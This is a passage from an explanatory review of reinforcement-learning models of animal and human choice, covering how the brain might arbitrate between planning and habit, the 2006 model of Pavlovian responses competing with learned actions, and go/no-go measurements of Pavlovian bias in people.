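Planning could also take mental effort, even when time is not short. Much of the evidence comes from the two-step task. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed it to detect both kinds of learning in the same choices (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). In a popular version, a person picks one of two spaceships. Each flies to its own planet 70 percent of the time and to the other planet the rest of the time. On the planet, the person chooses between two aliens, whose chances of giving treasure slowly change.

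Trials on which a spaceship takes the rare route and the person wins help distinguish the two kinds of learning. A model-free learner picks the same spaceship again because that choice led to a reward, while a model-based learner picks the other spaceship because it is more likely to reach the planet where the treasure was. People's choices show a mix of both patterns.

People plan less when they have other things to think about. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe an experiment in which people had to remember two numbers during some trials of this task. On those trials, they relied strongly on the model-free strategy and showed almost no planning. Daw and colleagues had predicted in 2005 that demanding tasks would discourage tree search. The result doesn't show whether people were unable to plan or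 judged that planning wasn't worth the effort.

Kool and colleagues favor a cost–benefit rule in which people keep track of how much reward each strategy earns in the current task and subtract a charge for the effort of planning. They state the rule in words, but it amounts to planning when

average reward from planning − cost of effort > average reward from habit

They could not test it with the original two-step task, because planning hardly increases reward in that task. In simulations, agents that planned more did not earn more, and among 197 people the correlation between planning and reward was only 0.10, too weak to distinguish from chance. So they designed a version with two starting states. Each state has a different pair of spaceships, but in both pairs one spaceship always goes to the first planet and the other to the second. After a good reward on one planet, a planner can return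 to it from either starting state, whereas a model-free learner must learn each route separately. In this version, planning did increase reward, and the correlation among 184 people was 0.55.

In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool and colleagues told people before each trial whether its reward would be multiplied by five. In the new task, people planned more on the high-stakes trials. In the original task, where planning earned nothing extra, the higher stakes made no difference. This second result suggests that people had learned whether planning was useful in each task, rather than simply thinking harder whenever more money was at stake.

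### Where the rules disagree

Multiplying the rewards by five doesn't make either controller more accurate, so Kool and colleagues argue that neither the 2005 rule nor the reliability rule can explain the effect of stakes. They think the rule of Keramati and colleagues can't readily explain it either, because that rule depends on how uncertain the stored values are.

That last criticism is a little too quick. If the stakes also multiplied the stored values by five, the value of information would rise fivefold while average reward over many trials would hardly change, so the rule would predict more planning. But it would then predict more planning in the original task too, because it assumes that planning gives perfect information. The difference between the two tasks is therefore stronger evidence against the rule than the effect of stakes alone.

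Keramati and colleagues' rule also differs from the 2005 model in experiments with two levers. The value of information depends on whether a better estimate could change the choice, so it falls to almost nothing when one food is clearly better than the other. In the 2005 model, the choice between habit and planning depends only on the uncertainties. Keramati and colleagues listed what each model predicts after long training, along with the prediction of Dickinson's theory, in which an animal stays goal-directed as long as it notices that its rate of responding affects its rate of reward.

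| Choice available after long training | Dickinson's theory | 2005 model | Keramati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lever | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two levers, same food | Habit | Either, depending on the model's settings | Planning |
| Two levers, different but equally good foods | Planning | Planning | Planning |
| Two levers, one food clearly better | Habit | Planning | Habit |

By 2011, experiments had covered only the first and third rows, where all three theories agree. Testing the second and fourth would be more informative, provided the rat can reach both levers at the same time, because a rat trained with each lever in a separate session never has to compare them.

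Keramati and colleagues proposed another test, which disrupts only what the goal-directed controller has learned. A rat first has moderate training to find food in one arm of a maze. The experimenter then places it directly in that arm several times, with food either appearing at random or absent. The rat doesn't practice the turn, so its habit of turning should be unaffected. In the 2005 model, the goal-directed controller becomes more uncertain, which could shift control to habit. Under Keramati and colleagues' rule, arbitration depends only on what the habitual controller has learned, so the rat should keep planning. The missing food might also teach the rat that the arm is worth less, so an experimenter would have to distinguish a change in the rat's expectations from a shift from planning to habit.

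Each of these rules must also avoid using more effort than it saves. Kool and colleagues object that calculating the value of information before every choice is demanding. Keramati and colleagues had already argued that a short formula gives the answer without the full average, so the calculation should be much faster than planning. Kool and colleagues prefer a rule in which the animal learns from experience how well each controller usually does in a given task. This would take little computation, but it would leave the animal poorly prepared when the task suddenly changed.

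The controllers might also cooperate. Daw and colleagues suggested in 2005 that an animal could search a few steps ahead and then use a stored value for the rest. In Dyna, a method Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, the model-based learner generates imagined experiences and the model-free learner uses them to update its stored values. An animal that did this while resting after devaluation could lower the stored value of pressing without touching the lever. Its pressing would then be sensitive to devaluation even though a stored value controlled it during the test.

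### Evidence from the brain

Lee and colleagues looked for signs of arbitration by scanning people's brains while they made choices whose results varied in predictability. Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower side of the frontal lobe, and in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front, tracked how reliable each learner was and how the two compared. These regions were less strongly coupled with areas that represent model-free values when planning had more weight. Lee and colleagues suggest that the brain may arbitrate by holding back the model-free system when planning should take over.

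Kim and colleagues scanned 22 of their participants and found that task complexity altered the reliability signals in the inferior prefrontal cortex. These studies support the idea that the brain represents something like reliability. They can't show that this activity determines which controller acts, because a region that only monitored the two controllers could produce the same correlations.

In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (2013), Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues tested the causal role of part of the upper side of the frontal lobe by disrupting it while people performed the two-step task. Disrupting the right side shifted people toward model-free choices. Disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity. But the region may be needed for planning itself rather than for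 arbitration, in which case disrupting it would give the habitual controller more influence even if arbitration were unaffected.

Other findings make it doubtful that the brain keeps the two sets of values apart. In the original two-step experiment, Daw and colleagues expected activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, to reflect only model-free prediction errors. The activity reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, in about the same proportions as each person's choices did. The controllers in the 2005 model were strictly separate for simplicity, but this result suggests they share information well before the final choice.

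*Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (2025) applies reliability-based arbitration to a simpler conflict in monkeys, between learning which stimulus is rewarded and learning which action is. Monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum favored the action-based strategy and responded faster than either control monkeys or monkeys with damage to the amygdala, a structure involved in emotional learning. The researchers could explain this apparent fault in arbitration by changing one parameter of their model and leaving the arbitration process intact. They suggest that the stimulus-based strategy takes more mental effort and that the monkeys with ventral striatum damage defaulted to the easier one.

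## 2006: a model in which Pavlovian responses compete with learned actions

Habit and planning should both teach a pigeon on an omission schedule to leave the lit key alone, however the brain divides control between them. Peter Dayan, Yael Niv and Nathaniel Daw had built the 2005 model of those two controllers. In 2006 they worked with Ben Seymour to add a competitor that could explain why the pigeon pecks anyway. The four proposed that the learned value of the light pushes the bird toward one fixed response, regardless of its outcome.

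### Three learned values and one fixed response

On each trial, the pigeon either withholds (N, for "no go") or pecks (G, for "go"). The reward r is 1 if it withholds and 0 if it pecks. The bird learns three values by the prediction-error rule, all starting at 0:

- v is the value of the situation in which the key is lit. It changes on every trial.
- qN is the value of withholding. It changes only when the bird withholds.
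- qG is the value of pecking. It changes only when the bird pecks.

For simplicity, the model uses one model-free learner to represent all instrumental control. The learner evaluates each action by its advantage, which is the action's value minus v. If the bird has been getting grain on half its trials, v is about 0.5, so withholding (qN = 1) has an advantage of 0.5 and pecking (qG = 0) has an advantage of −0.5.

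The Pavlovian controller doesn't compare actions. Its response to a signal of food is approach, which for a pigeon facing a lit key means pecking. It therefore adds v to the strength of pecking and nothing to the strength of withholding. The Pavlovian weight ω, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of control given to this innate response, and the instrumental learner gets the remaining 1 − ω:

- strength of withholding = (1 − ω)(qN − v)
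- strength of pecking = (1 − ω)(qG − v) + ωv

The softmax rule depends only on the difference between the two strengths. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the v in the advantages and leaves (1 − ω)(qN − qG) − ωv. The probability of withholding is therefore

p(withhold) = σ(µ[(1 − ω)(qN − qG) − ωv])

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to 0.5 and large positive numbers to values close to 1. The choice steepness µ sets how consistently the bird follows the stronger tendency. The first term in the square brackets is what the bird has learned about its actions, and the second is the pull of the light.

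Every value starts at 0, so the bird is at first equally likely to peck or withhold. With µ = 5, η = 0.2 and a high Pavlovian weight, ω = 0.8, if the bird withholds and gets grain, v and qN both rise to 0.2. The probability of withholding on the next trial then falls to σ(5 × [0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2]) = σ(−0.6), or 35 percent. Withholding becomes less likely even though it was rewarded, because the bird also learned that the light means food. With ω = 0.2, the same grain would have raised the probability to 65 percent. The model can thus explain why pigeons on an omission schedule start to peck.

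If the bird with ω = 0.8 now pecks, it gets no reward. The value of the light falls to 0.16, and the probability of withholding recovers to 39 percent. The urge to peck therefore weakens with each lost reward and strengthens with each reward received.

### Where the pecking settles

Over many trials, these opposing effects can balance. By then qN is close to 1 and qG is still 0. Grain comes on exactly those trials when the bird withholds, so v settles at the probability of withholding, p. Putting these values into the formula gives

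p = σ(µ[1 − ω − ωp])

Because p appears on both sides of the formula, it has to be found by computer or by trial and error. Dayan and colleagues simulated ω = 0.2 and ω = 0.8 with µ = 5. The other figures below follow from the same formula.

| Pavlovian weight ω | Trials withheld, µ = 5 | Trials withheld, µ very large | Trials withheld, µ = 5, if the light always kept a value of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
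| 0 | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 24% | 0% | 1% |

The last column shows the results without the feedback, as if losing food did not make the light a poorer signal. At ω = 0.8, the bird would collect only 5 percent of its grain instead of 38 percent. With the feedback, even a bird with no instrumental control (ω = 1) gets about a quarter of its grain when µ = 5, because its pecking loses food, which makes the light a poorer signal and reduces further pecking.

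At ω = 2/3, the learned reason to withhold has a strength of 1/3. If the bird gets grain on half its trials, v is 1/2 and the pull of the light is 2/3 × 1/2, also 1/3. The two cancel, so the bird withholds half the time, which keeps v at 1/2. Because µ multiplies the difference between the two, which is zero, the result is the same for any µ.

Above that weight, choosing more decisively makes the bird lose more food. Hunger could have the same effect, because if it multiplies the worth of grain for both controllers, it multiplies everything inside the brackets, as a larger µ would. Doubling the worth of grain lowers withholding from 38 to 34 percent at ω = 0.8 but raises it from 69 to 76 percent at ω = 0.5. A high Pavlovian weight could therefore explain why the Brelands' pigs rooted more when they were hungrier. This explanation assumes that hunger affects both controllers equally, but Dayan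 and colleagues note a debate about how far Pavlovian values reflect hunger directly, without new learning.

The formula also accounts for Schwartz and Williams's yoked comparison of red and white keys. Pecking the white key had no effect on the grain, so qN − qG is 0 for that key. With ω = 0.8 and µ = 5, the model predicts pecking on 82 percent of white-key trials and 62 percent of red-key trials, although grain follows both keys equally often. Real pigeons also pecked the white key more but kept pecking the red one.

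The model's ability to match the overall rate of pecking is less impressive, because it can produce many different rates. With µ = 5, ω would have to be between about 0.67 and 0.85 to match Schwartz's pigeons, which pecked on 50 to 66 percent of trials, and below 0.3 to match the one bird in the 1969 experiment that collected over 90 percent of its grain. Dayan and colleagues offered the model as a teaching example and did not fit it to individual birds. An independent measure of ω would make the model much easier to refute.

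### A light that draws the agent off its route

A pigeon in an omission experiment has very few options, so Dayan and colleagues simulated an agent in a maze of 8 by 12 squares to see how Pavlovian control might affect a longer series of choices. Food worth 1 lies just inside an n-shaped fence, and the agent already knows the way to it. Each step away multiplies the food's value by 0.9, so it is worth 0.59 from five steps away and 0.53 from six. Because these values are so close, the agent moves reliably toward the food only if µ is large.

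A light that once accompanied food then comes on in another part of the maze. The agent can see it from every square, and its Pavlovian controller favors moving toward it. The model blends these preferences with the instrumental ones as before, but the agent now has four possible moves instead of two actions.

The agent mostly heads for the food when ω is small, and heads for the light from almost anywhere when ω is large. At intermediate values, where it heads depends on where it starts. Dayan and colleagues mapped the squares from which the agent was likely to reach the light first, and called the boundary of this region an event horizon.

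For example, the agent might be in a straight corridor between the food and the light, with the pull of each falling by a tenth with every step of distance. At ω = 0.5, the agent will probably move toward whichever is closer. At ω = 0.4, the light must be at least four steps closer than the food to have the stronger pull, whereas at ω = 0.6 it has the stronger pull even when it is three steps farther away than the food.

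After reaching the light, the agent would presumably go on to the food, so it would be delayed but might still eat. The Brelands' raccoon similarly delayed its food by rubbing its coins. The maze illustrates a possibility but doesn't test it. No animal ran the maze, and the simulated agent knew everything it needed from the start.

The agent's approach to the light may also be more sophisticated than a real animal's. Dayan and colleagues computed its Pavlovian preferences in the same way as its route to the food, so these preferences take account of the fence. They cite Wolfgang Köhler's 1925 account of dogs that saw food behind a boomerang-shaped fence. When he released the dogs far enough away, they ran around the fence and ate. When he released them close to it, they ran toward the food and failed to reach it. A controller that moved toward visible food would explain this better than one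 that took account of the fence.

### Effort and fear

Signals of reward also affect how hard an animal works. In Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, a rat learns in separate sessions that a tone signals food and that pressing a lever earns food. If the tone then sounds while the lever is available, the rat presses faster, sometimes even when the tone had signaled a different food. Dayan and colleagues did not simulate this effect. Their model represents which action an animal chooses, but not how fast or forcefully it acts. If the rat's innate response to the tone is to go to the food tray, the formula also suggests that the tone should make the rat press less.

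Dayan's earlier model, in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, had a separate mechanism for transfer, in which Pavlovian prediction errors control how vigorously an animal carries out a habit. *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* instead kept the idea of adding Pavlovian and instrumental strengths and applied it to people. Signals of reward promoted approach and inhibited withdrawal, and signals of loss did the opposite. Adding the two strengths can therefore account for transfer, provided that the Pavlovian term depends on the kind of action a person is performing.

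Pavlovian-instrumental transfer may not require a separate Pavlovian controller, however. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* explains it as a response bias within a single planning model. A signal can make an action more likely without changing what that action earns, so transfer alone is weaker evidence for a separate controller than pecking that continues even when it prevents food delivery.

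Fear is missing from the 2006 equations too. Dayan and Seymour (2009), in *Values and actions in aversion*, later described how innate responses to danger can help, harm or make no difference to instrumental choices. The formula can be extended to a harmful case. Let a shock be worth −1, and let it follow a warning light only when the rat freezes. If freezing is the innate response to danger, its probability settles where

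p(freeze) = σ(µ[ωp − (1 − ω)])

The plus sign before ωp reverses the feedback, so freezing strengthens the urge to freeze. With µ = 5 and ω = 0.8, the rat freezes on 94 percent of trials and the pigeon pecks on 62 percent. These numbers come from an untested extension of the model, but they show that the same Pavlovian weight could be more harmful when the innate response causes the event that triggers it.

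People can also perform movements worse when they expect a shock. *Aversive Pavlovian Responses Affect Human Instrumental Motor Performance* reports that this impairment persisted in a final block, when participants knew no more shocks would come, but only in those with low average performance. A learned response to danger may therefore continue after a person stops believing the danger is real.

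### Why misbehavior might take weeks to appear

The formula does not predict the long delay before the Brelands' pigs started rooting, because with a high ω the signal starts to influence behavior after the first reward. Dayan and colleagues suggested that the missing factor might be the transition from planning to habit.

An animal that is planning can predict that rooting at the coin will delay the food, so it can rule rooting out. A habitual controller doesn't predict the delay, so the Pavlovian urge to root competes directly with its stored values. Dayan and colleagues therefore conjectured that Pavlovian responses interfere more with habits than with plans. If so, a pig would carry coins well while it was planning and start to root once carrying became a habit.

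Suppose that planning keeps the effective Pavlovian weight at 0.2 and that the weight rises to 0.8 when habit takes over. On an omission schedule with µ = 5, the share of its food that the animal collects would fall from 95 percent to 38 percent, although the rule for earning food had not changed. Dayan and colleagues did not simulate this transition because the instrumental learner in their model is habitual from the start.

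They proposed testing the conjecture with brain damage that removes one instrumental controller and spares the other. Rats with a damaged dorsolateral striatum, which tend to keep planning, should lose less food to Pavlovian responses, while rats that can't plan should lose more. Apparently no one has run this experiment. The closest result, described by Nelson, is that silencing the dorsolateral striatum helped rats adapt when pressing a lever began to delay their reward. But the control rats may have adapted more slowly simply because their habit was slow to change.

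Transfer experiments provide indirect evidence. Wiltgen, Sinclair and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice*, trained 23 mice to press one lever for grain pellets and another for chocolate pellets. One group worked on ratio schedules and the other on interval schedules, and the two pressed at similar rates. After the mice had eaten their fill of one food, the ratio group pressed less for that food, but the interval group did not selectively reduce its pressing. By this test, the ratio group's pressing was goal-directed and the interval group's was habitual.

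All the mice then learned that a tone and a noise signaled the two foods. After eight days of this training, the signals increased lever pressing only in the interval group. After eight more days, they increased it in both groups, but considerably more in the interval group. The signals thus affected habits more than goal-directed actions, although some other difference between the schedules may also have mattered.

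Corbit and Janak (2016), in *Changes in the Influence of Alcohol-Paired Stimuli on Alcohol Seeking*, varied the amount of training instead. Rats pressed a lever for a weak alcohol solution in either 14 or 56 daily sessions. Earlier tests had shown that this response was sensitive to devaluation after the shorter training but not after the longer training. Both groups then had eight sessions in which a sound signaled alcohol. In the test, the two groups pressed at similar rates without the sound, but the sound increased pressing more in the rats with longer training.

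The same happened in rats that worked for sugar water and heard a signal for it. But in a third experiment, rats had pressed for alcohol and learned separate signals for alcohol and sugar water. Longer training increased the effect of the alcohol signal but not the sugar signal. If habits were more open to every signal of reward, both effects should have grown. Corbit and Janak also caution that earlier studies had not found a simple relationship between training and transfer.

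These experiments support part of the conjecture, but in all of them the signal made the animal do more of what it had learned, whereas the Brelands' pigs did something else instead. Habits might be easier to speed up than plans but no easier to displace, so the omission experiment is still needed.

Evidence from people is mixed. *Don't Think, Just Feel the Music* (2016) found that, among 243 people, those with stronger Pavlovian-instrumental transfer tended to plan less in the two-step task. This fits the conjecture, but a third characteristic could cause both tendencies.

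Park, Doh and colleagues (2023), in *The neurocognitive role of working memory load*, tried to alter the balance directly. Their 49 participants learned whether to press a button or do nothing in response to each of four pictures, either to win money or to avoid losing it. In one condition they also had to remember which picture they had seen two trials earlier. This load reduced accuracy from 80 to 72 percent. If the load weakened planning and made people rely more on habit, Pavlovian responses should have interfered more. But the average gap in accuracy between trials where the innate tendency helped and trials where it hurt was the same in both conditions. However, the task may have involved little planning anyway, because each response could be rewarded immediately.

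Planning, too, may be less well protected than the conjecture implies. Dolan and Dayan suggest that Pavlovian control can influence the search itself, for instance by affecting which branches of a decision tree a planner leaves unexplored. A planner that skipped every branch beginning with a loss would miss a larger gain later in one of them. The Pavlovian error would then already be in the plan itself rather than come from the habit.

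Transfer may also have a planned component. Wirth and Schad (2024), in *Assessing model-based and model-free Pavlovian-instrumental transfer using a novel two-stage paradigm*, tested ten people for model-free and model-based (planned) influences. The data were 3.9 times as likely if a model-free influence existed as if it did not, but only 1.3 times as likely for a model-based influence. This is very weak evidence for a planned component, and it comes from a small sample.

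### Two routes or three controllers

People also act against their own plans, as when a dieter eats a cream bun. Theories of self-control often explain this with two systems. In *Animal Spirits*, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue describe a deliberative system that weighs options against broad goals and an affective system of emotions and drives. Dayan and colleagues write that the affective system has only short-term goals, while the deliberative system has both short- and long-term goals and can override the affective system with willpower, which takes effort.

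This theory can produce hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value rises especially steeply as it gets near. Suppose a reward's present value is its size divided by one plus the delay in days. Ten days before a reward of 10 is due, its present value is 0.91, while a reward of 15 due two days later has a present value of 1.15, so a person will prefer the larger reward. Once the smaller reward is available immediately, it is worth 10 and the larger is worth 5, so the person switches to the smaller one. On the two-system view, the affective system's bias toward what is available now can cause this kind of reversal.

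Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, divides the mind differently, into a largely implicit route and an explicit one. In his theory, genes specify perhaps 100 basic rewards and punishers, such as sweet tastes and pain, and the animal learns which actions obtain or avoid them. This implicit route tends to favor the greatest immediate reward. The explicit route uses reasoning with many "if … then" steps, which lets people give up a reward now for a better one later. It also lets them adopt goals that don't benefit their genes, such as devoting their life to science instead of having children.

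Rolls expects the implicit route to be especially useful when an action must be fast or there are too many factors to reason about. Reasoning should take over when the implicit route keeps making errors. But neither route can dominate for long in evolution. If reasoning too often overrode the goals that genes specify, selection would favor people with stronger emotions.

Neither theory's account of conflicting goals explains why a pigeon keeps pecking on an omission schedule. Pecking brings no food at all, so the bird isn't giving up a later meal for an earlier one. A system that selected actions only to get grain soon would withhold the peck, and so would one that planned for the long term. Rolls's claim that genes specify rewards and leave actions open describes instrumental control well, but on that claim alone, the pigeon should learn to withhold the peck as it would learn any other action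 that brings grain.

In the 2006 model, the Pavlovian and instrumental controllers can assign value to the same thing and still conflict, because they differ in the actions they can produce. Animals will learn to press a lever just to turn on a light that has accompanied food, so the light has value for instrumental control as well as for Pavlovian control, which makes animals approach the light once it is on. Instrumental control can learn to peck, wait or walk away, depending on what works. Pavlovian control has a small, fixed set of actions, so it can fail to get food that both controllers value.

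This suggests another explanation for the cream bun. A person walking to work may stop at a bakery because the sight of a bun triggers approach, even though getting to work matters as much as before. Dayan and colleagues add that the bakery might bend the person's whole route, as the light does in the maze. *Pavlovian impatience* explains the appeal of immediate rewards in a similar way, with the sight of a drink becoming enough to prompt a sip. Pavlovian control often looks shortsighted because it makes people approach things that are within reach.

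The two explanations make different predictions when approaching a reward is the wrong way to get it. If a person would get the bun soonest by stepping back from the counter, a purely short-term system should make them step back, whereas Pavlovian control should still favor moving forward. Hershberger's chicks faced this problem because the food moved away when they walked toward it, although their failure has other possible explanations.

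| Behavior | Habit and planning | Short-term and long-term goals | Pavlovian control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pigeon pecks a lit key although pecking cancels its grain | Unexplained after enough learning | Unexplained, because pecking brings no food sooner | Explained by innate approach |
| A rat presses a lever for food it no longer wants | Explained by habit | Unexplained, because the food serves neither goal | Unexplained if the response is a trained lever press |
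| A dieter eats a bun that is within reach | Explained if eating buns is a habit | Explained by the short-term goal | Explained by approach to the bun |
| A person chooses a smaller, earlier sum of money on paper | Unexplained by the division alone | Explained by the short-term goal | Unexplained, because there is nothing to approach |

Defenders of a two-route account can best reply that an affective or implicit route can contain fixed responses as well as short-term goals. The "hot" system in *A hot/cool-system analysis of delay of gratification* (1999) seems much like the Pavlovian controller, since it is reflexive, is initially controlled by innate triggers and underlies Pavlovian conditioning.

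Rolls's description of the brain also includes such responses. He distinguishes five levels: reflexes, learned bodily responses and approach, habits, goal-directed actions, and reasoning. The pigeon's peck would belong to the second level, and his "two routes" would group the levels by whether genes or reasoning set the goal.

This reply works, but making it means accepting the main point of the 2006 model, that fixed responses can compete with learned actions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to group the controllers. Grouping habits with Pavlovian responses has a drawback, because an omission schedule should eventually eliminate a habit but may leave much of a Pavlovian response in place. A theory that puts both in one route still needs a rule for when one prevails over the other.

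Rolls also gives a reason to distinguish Pavlovian responses from emotion. Damage to the amygdala can impair some Pavlovian responses in people while leaving most of their emotional feelings nearly unchanged. If that is right, it could be misleading to call a pigeon's peck emotional just because it is innate and hard to suppress.

The two-route theories still have an advantage in explaining human self-control. Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people discount future rewards hyperbolically even in purely cognitive tasks, where no apparent Pavlovian response competes with the choice. Pavlovian approach also can't explain a considered decision not to have children. Dayan (2021) returned to the conflict between temptation and long-term goals in *When will's wont wants wanting*, using Pavlovian control alongside several other distinctions, including the one between liking and wanting a reward.

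## From 2011: measuring Pavlovian bias in people

Testing the 2006 model requires an independent measure of the Pavlovian weight ω, and experiments with people have come closest to providing one. In these experiments, people learn whether to press a button or leave it alone for small sums of money. Researchers can then fit a model to a few hundred of one person's choices to estimate how strongly the prospect of winning or losing pushes that person toward acting or holding back. They call this push Pavlovian bias.

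### Collecting and throwing away mushrooms

One way to measure the bias is Pavlovian–instrumental transfer, in which a separately learned signal of reward usually increases responding. A signal of punishment usually reduces responding for reward, an effect called conditioned suppression.

In most transfer experiments the response is a kind of approach, so it is hard to tell whether a signal of reward encourages approach in particular or just makes the animal more active. Quentin Huys and colleagues separated these possibilities in 2011, in *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence*. Their 46 participants sorted mushrooms on a computer screen. In the approach block, they could move the cursor onto a mushroom and click to collect it, or do nothing. In the withdrawal block, acting meant getting rid of the mushroom, which some people did by moving the cursor away and clicking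 in an empty box, and others by releasing a button they had been holding down.

In each block, acting was correct for half the mushrooms and doing nothing was correct for the rest. Correct responses usually won €0.20 and wrong ones usually lost €0.20, so approach and withdrawal were equally profitable. The participants then watched abstract pictures, each followed by a fixed outcome between a €1 loss and a €1 gain. In the test, these pictures appeared behind the mushrooms but were unrelated to the correct response.

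Pictures that had predicted gains made people collect more mushrooms and throw fewer away, and pictures that had predicted losses did the opposite. The effect appeared in 45 of the 46 people for collecting and in 30 for throwing away. A general rise in activity can't explain this, because the same picture made one action more likely and the other less likely.

It is less clear whether the bias applies to the movement or to the person's idea of it, because "collect" and "throw away" differed in both. If the bias applies to the idea, the pictures may have influenced deliberate choices as well as reflexive ones.

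### The go/no-go task

A pigeon on an omission schedule has one signal that both predicts food and calls for restraint. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, put people in a similar position. On each trial, one of four abstract pictures appeared for a second, followed after a short delay by a circle on the left or right of the screen. The person could "go" by pressing the button for that side, or "no-go" by not pressing. The four pictures stood for four conditions:

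- Go to win: pressing usually wins £1.
- Go to avoid losing: pressing usually prevents a loss of £1.
- No-go to win: not pressing usually wins £1.
- No-go to avoid losing: not pressing usually prevents a loss of £1.

The correct response brought the better outcome 80 percent of the time and the wrong response 20 percent of the time. Participants knew that either response could be correct, but they had to learn which one was correct for each picture. They had 60 trials per picture.

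The 47 participants were better at learning to press when they could win and at learning to hold back when they could lose. Instrumental control alone should not produce this difference. *Interindividual differences in Pavlovian influence on learning are consistent* (Saeedpour, Hossein and colleagues, 2023) describes the original accuracies as nearly perfect for go to win, close to chance for no-go to win, and in between for the other two conditions. Only 26 participants mastered all four conditions by the researchers' criteria, which included 80 percent correct in the second half of the experiment.

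To explain this pattern, Guitart-Masip and colleagues fitted a series of learning models. In the best one, the two responses have these strengths:

- strength of go = Q(go) + b + πV
- strength of no-go = Q(no-go)

Q is the learned value of each response, and b is a constant preference for pressing. V is the average outcome after the picture, whatever the person does. The Pavlovian bias π, which can't be negative, sets how strongly a good average outcome favors pressing and a bad one discourages it. Unlike ω in the 2006 model, π adds Pavlovian influence without reducing the instrumental contribution. The model also multiplies each outcome by a sensitivity ρ, the effective size of £1 for that person.

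For example, let ρ = 4 and b = 0.6, and ignore lapses of attention. Once the values settle, the correct response is worth 2.4 more than the wrong one in every condition. The softmax rule then gives these results:

| Condition | People's accuracy in 2012 | Example with π = 0 | Example with π = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to win | Nearly perfect | 95% | 99% |
| Go to avoid losing | Intermediate | 95% | 91% |
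| No-go to avoid losing | Intermediate | 86% | 92% |
| No-go to win | Close to chance | 86% | 57% |

In the no-go to win condition, someone who withholds on 57 percent of trials wins often enough for V to reach about 2.2. The Pavlovian push to act is then about 1.5, which together with b almost cancels the learned preference for withholding. As with the pigeon, winning more often strengthens this push.

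The model also fitted better than one with different sensitivities to reward and punishment but no Pavlovian bias. Different sensitivities could make people learn more from wins than from losses, but they can't easily explain why the prospect of winning makes it easier to press and harder to hold back.

Some people do much worse than chance when they have to withhold a response to win. Guitart-Masip, Duzel and colleagues (2014) call this condition a human analog of an omission schedule in *Action versus valence in decision making*. When Saeedpour and colleagues gave 114 people the task online for a second time, a quarter of them withheld on at most about 21 percent of these trials. A person who withholds on 21 percent of the trials wins on about a third of them, while withholding every time would win on 80 percent.

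The comparison with pigeons is limited because a wrong press still wins a fifth of the time. Guitart-Masip and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that a person who wins by pressing early on may keep pressing and never learn that withholding works better. People may also learn more readily from some responses than from others. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Dorfman and Gershman, 2019) describes an experiment in which people learned faster from rewarded presses than from rewarded restraint, and more slowly from punished restraint than from punished presses. This bias in instrumental learning could therefore cause some of the difficulty that the fitted model attributes to a separate Pavlovian influence.

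People who know the rules avoid most of these errors. According to a 2014 review by Guitart-Masip and colleagues, those who receive careful instructions and plenty of practice choose correctly on more than 95 percent of trials, although they still press more slowly when they might be punished.

The basic effect has held up well in other laboratories. For instance, *Striatal BOLD and midfrontal theta power express motivation for action* found that 36 people pressed more often and faster when they could win than when they could only avoid a loss. The effect may depend on a direct link between a cue, an action and an outcome. *Effects of reward and punishment on the interaction between going and stopping*, whose task had no such link, found that reward and punishment affected performance in much the same way.

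### Losses that cut a plan short

In these experiments, Pavlovian bias affects whether a person acts. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (2012), Huys and other colleagues proposed that it can also affect which plans a person considers. Their participants planned sequences of moves, with each move bringing a gain or loss. People tended to stop evaluating a sequence once it reached a large loss, even when this was a poor strategy. The researchers called this Pavlovian pruning because it cuts off a branch of the decision tree.

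Suppose one route loses 70 points and then gains 140, while another gains 20 points twice. The first is better by 30 points, but a person who stops evaluating it at the loss never counts the 140 and chooses the second. With ordinary loss aversion, the 70-point loss feels larger, but the person still counts the later gain. The researchers found pruning in addition to loss aversion. People with more symptoms of low mood, but no clinical disorder, pruned more.

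Pruning can be reasonable, since every planner has to leave some branches unexplored. It seems Pavlovian here because large losses triggered it even when it was harmful, much as a food signal triggers pecking even when pecking cancels the food. The analogy is plausible but not conclusive, because people might also have learned from experience that plans with a large early loss seldom turn out well.

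### Frontal control of the bias

Much of the research on why the bias varies between people and from moment to moment has focused on the frontal cortex. In the 2012 experiment, people who mastered all four conditions had more activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in stopping actions, when they had to hold back. The scans did not show where the bias itself arises. Activity in the striatum rose with the learned value of pressing and fell with the learned value of not pressing, and this pattern was the same whether the person could win or lose.

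In 2013, James Cavanagh and colleagues recorded theta, an electrical rhythm of roughly four to eight cycles per second, from the scalp over the middle of the frontal cortex. According to *Emotional cues reduce Pavlovian interference in feedback-based go and nogo learning*, people with stronger theta were better able to overcome the bias, and the same person overcame it better when their theta was stronger. This is a correlation, and theta might only reflect that a conflict has arisen. More direct evidence comes from a later experiment in which a weak electric current over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex reduced the bias.

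Drug experiments also suggest a role for frontal control. The drug levodopa, which raises dopamine, weakened the link between winning and pressing, even though dopamine supports active pursuit of reward and more of it might be expected to make restraint harder. Guitart-Masip and colleagues note that dopamine also supports working memory, which may help people learn the rules. But the extra memory load in Park and colleagues' experiment did not increase Pavlovian interference, so working memory may not be the explanation.

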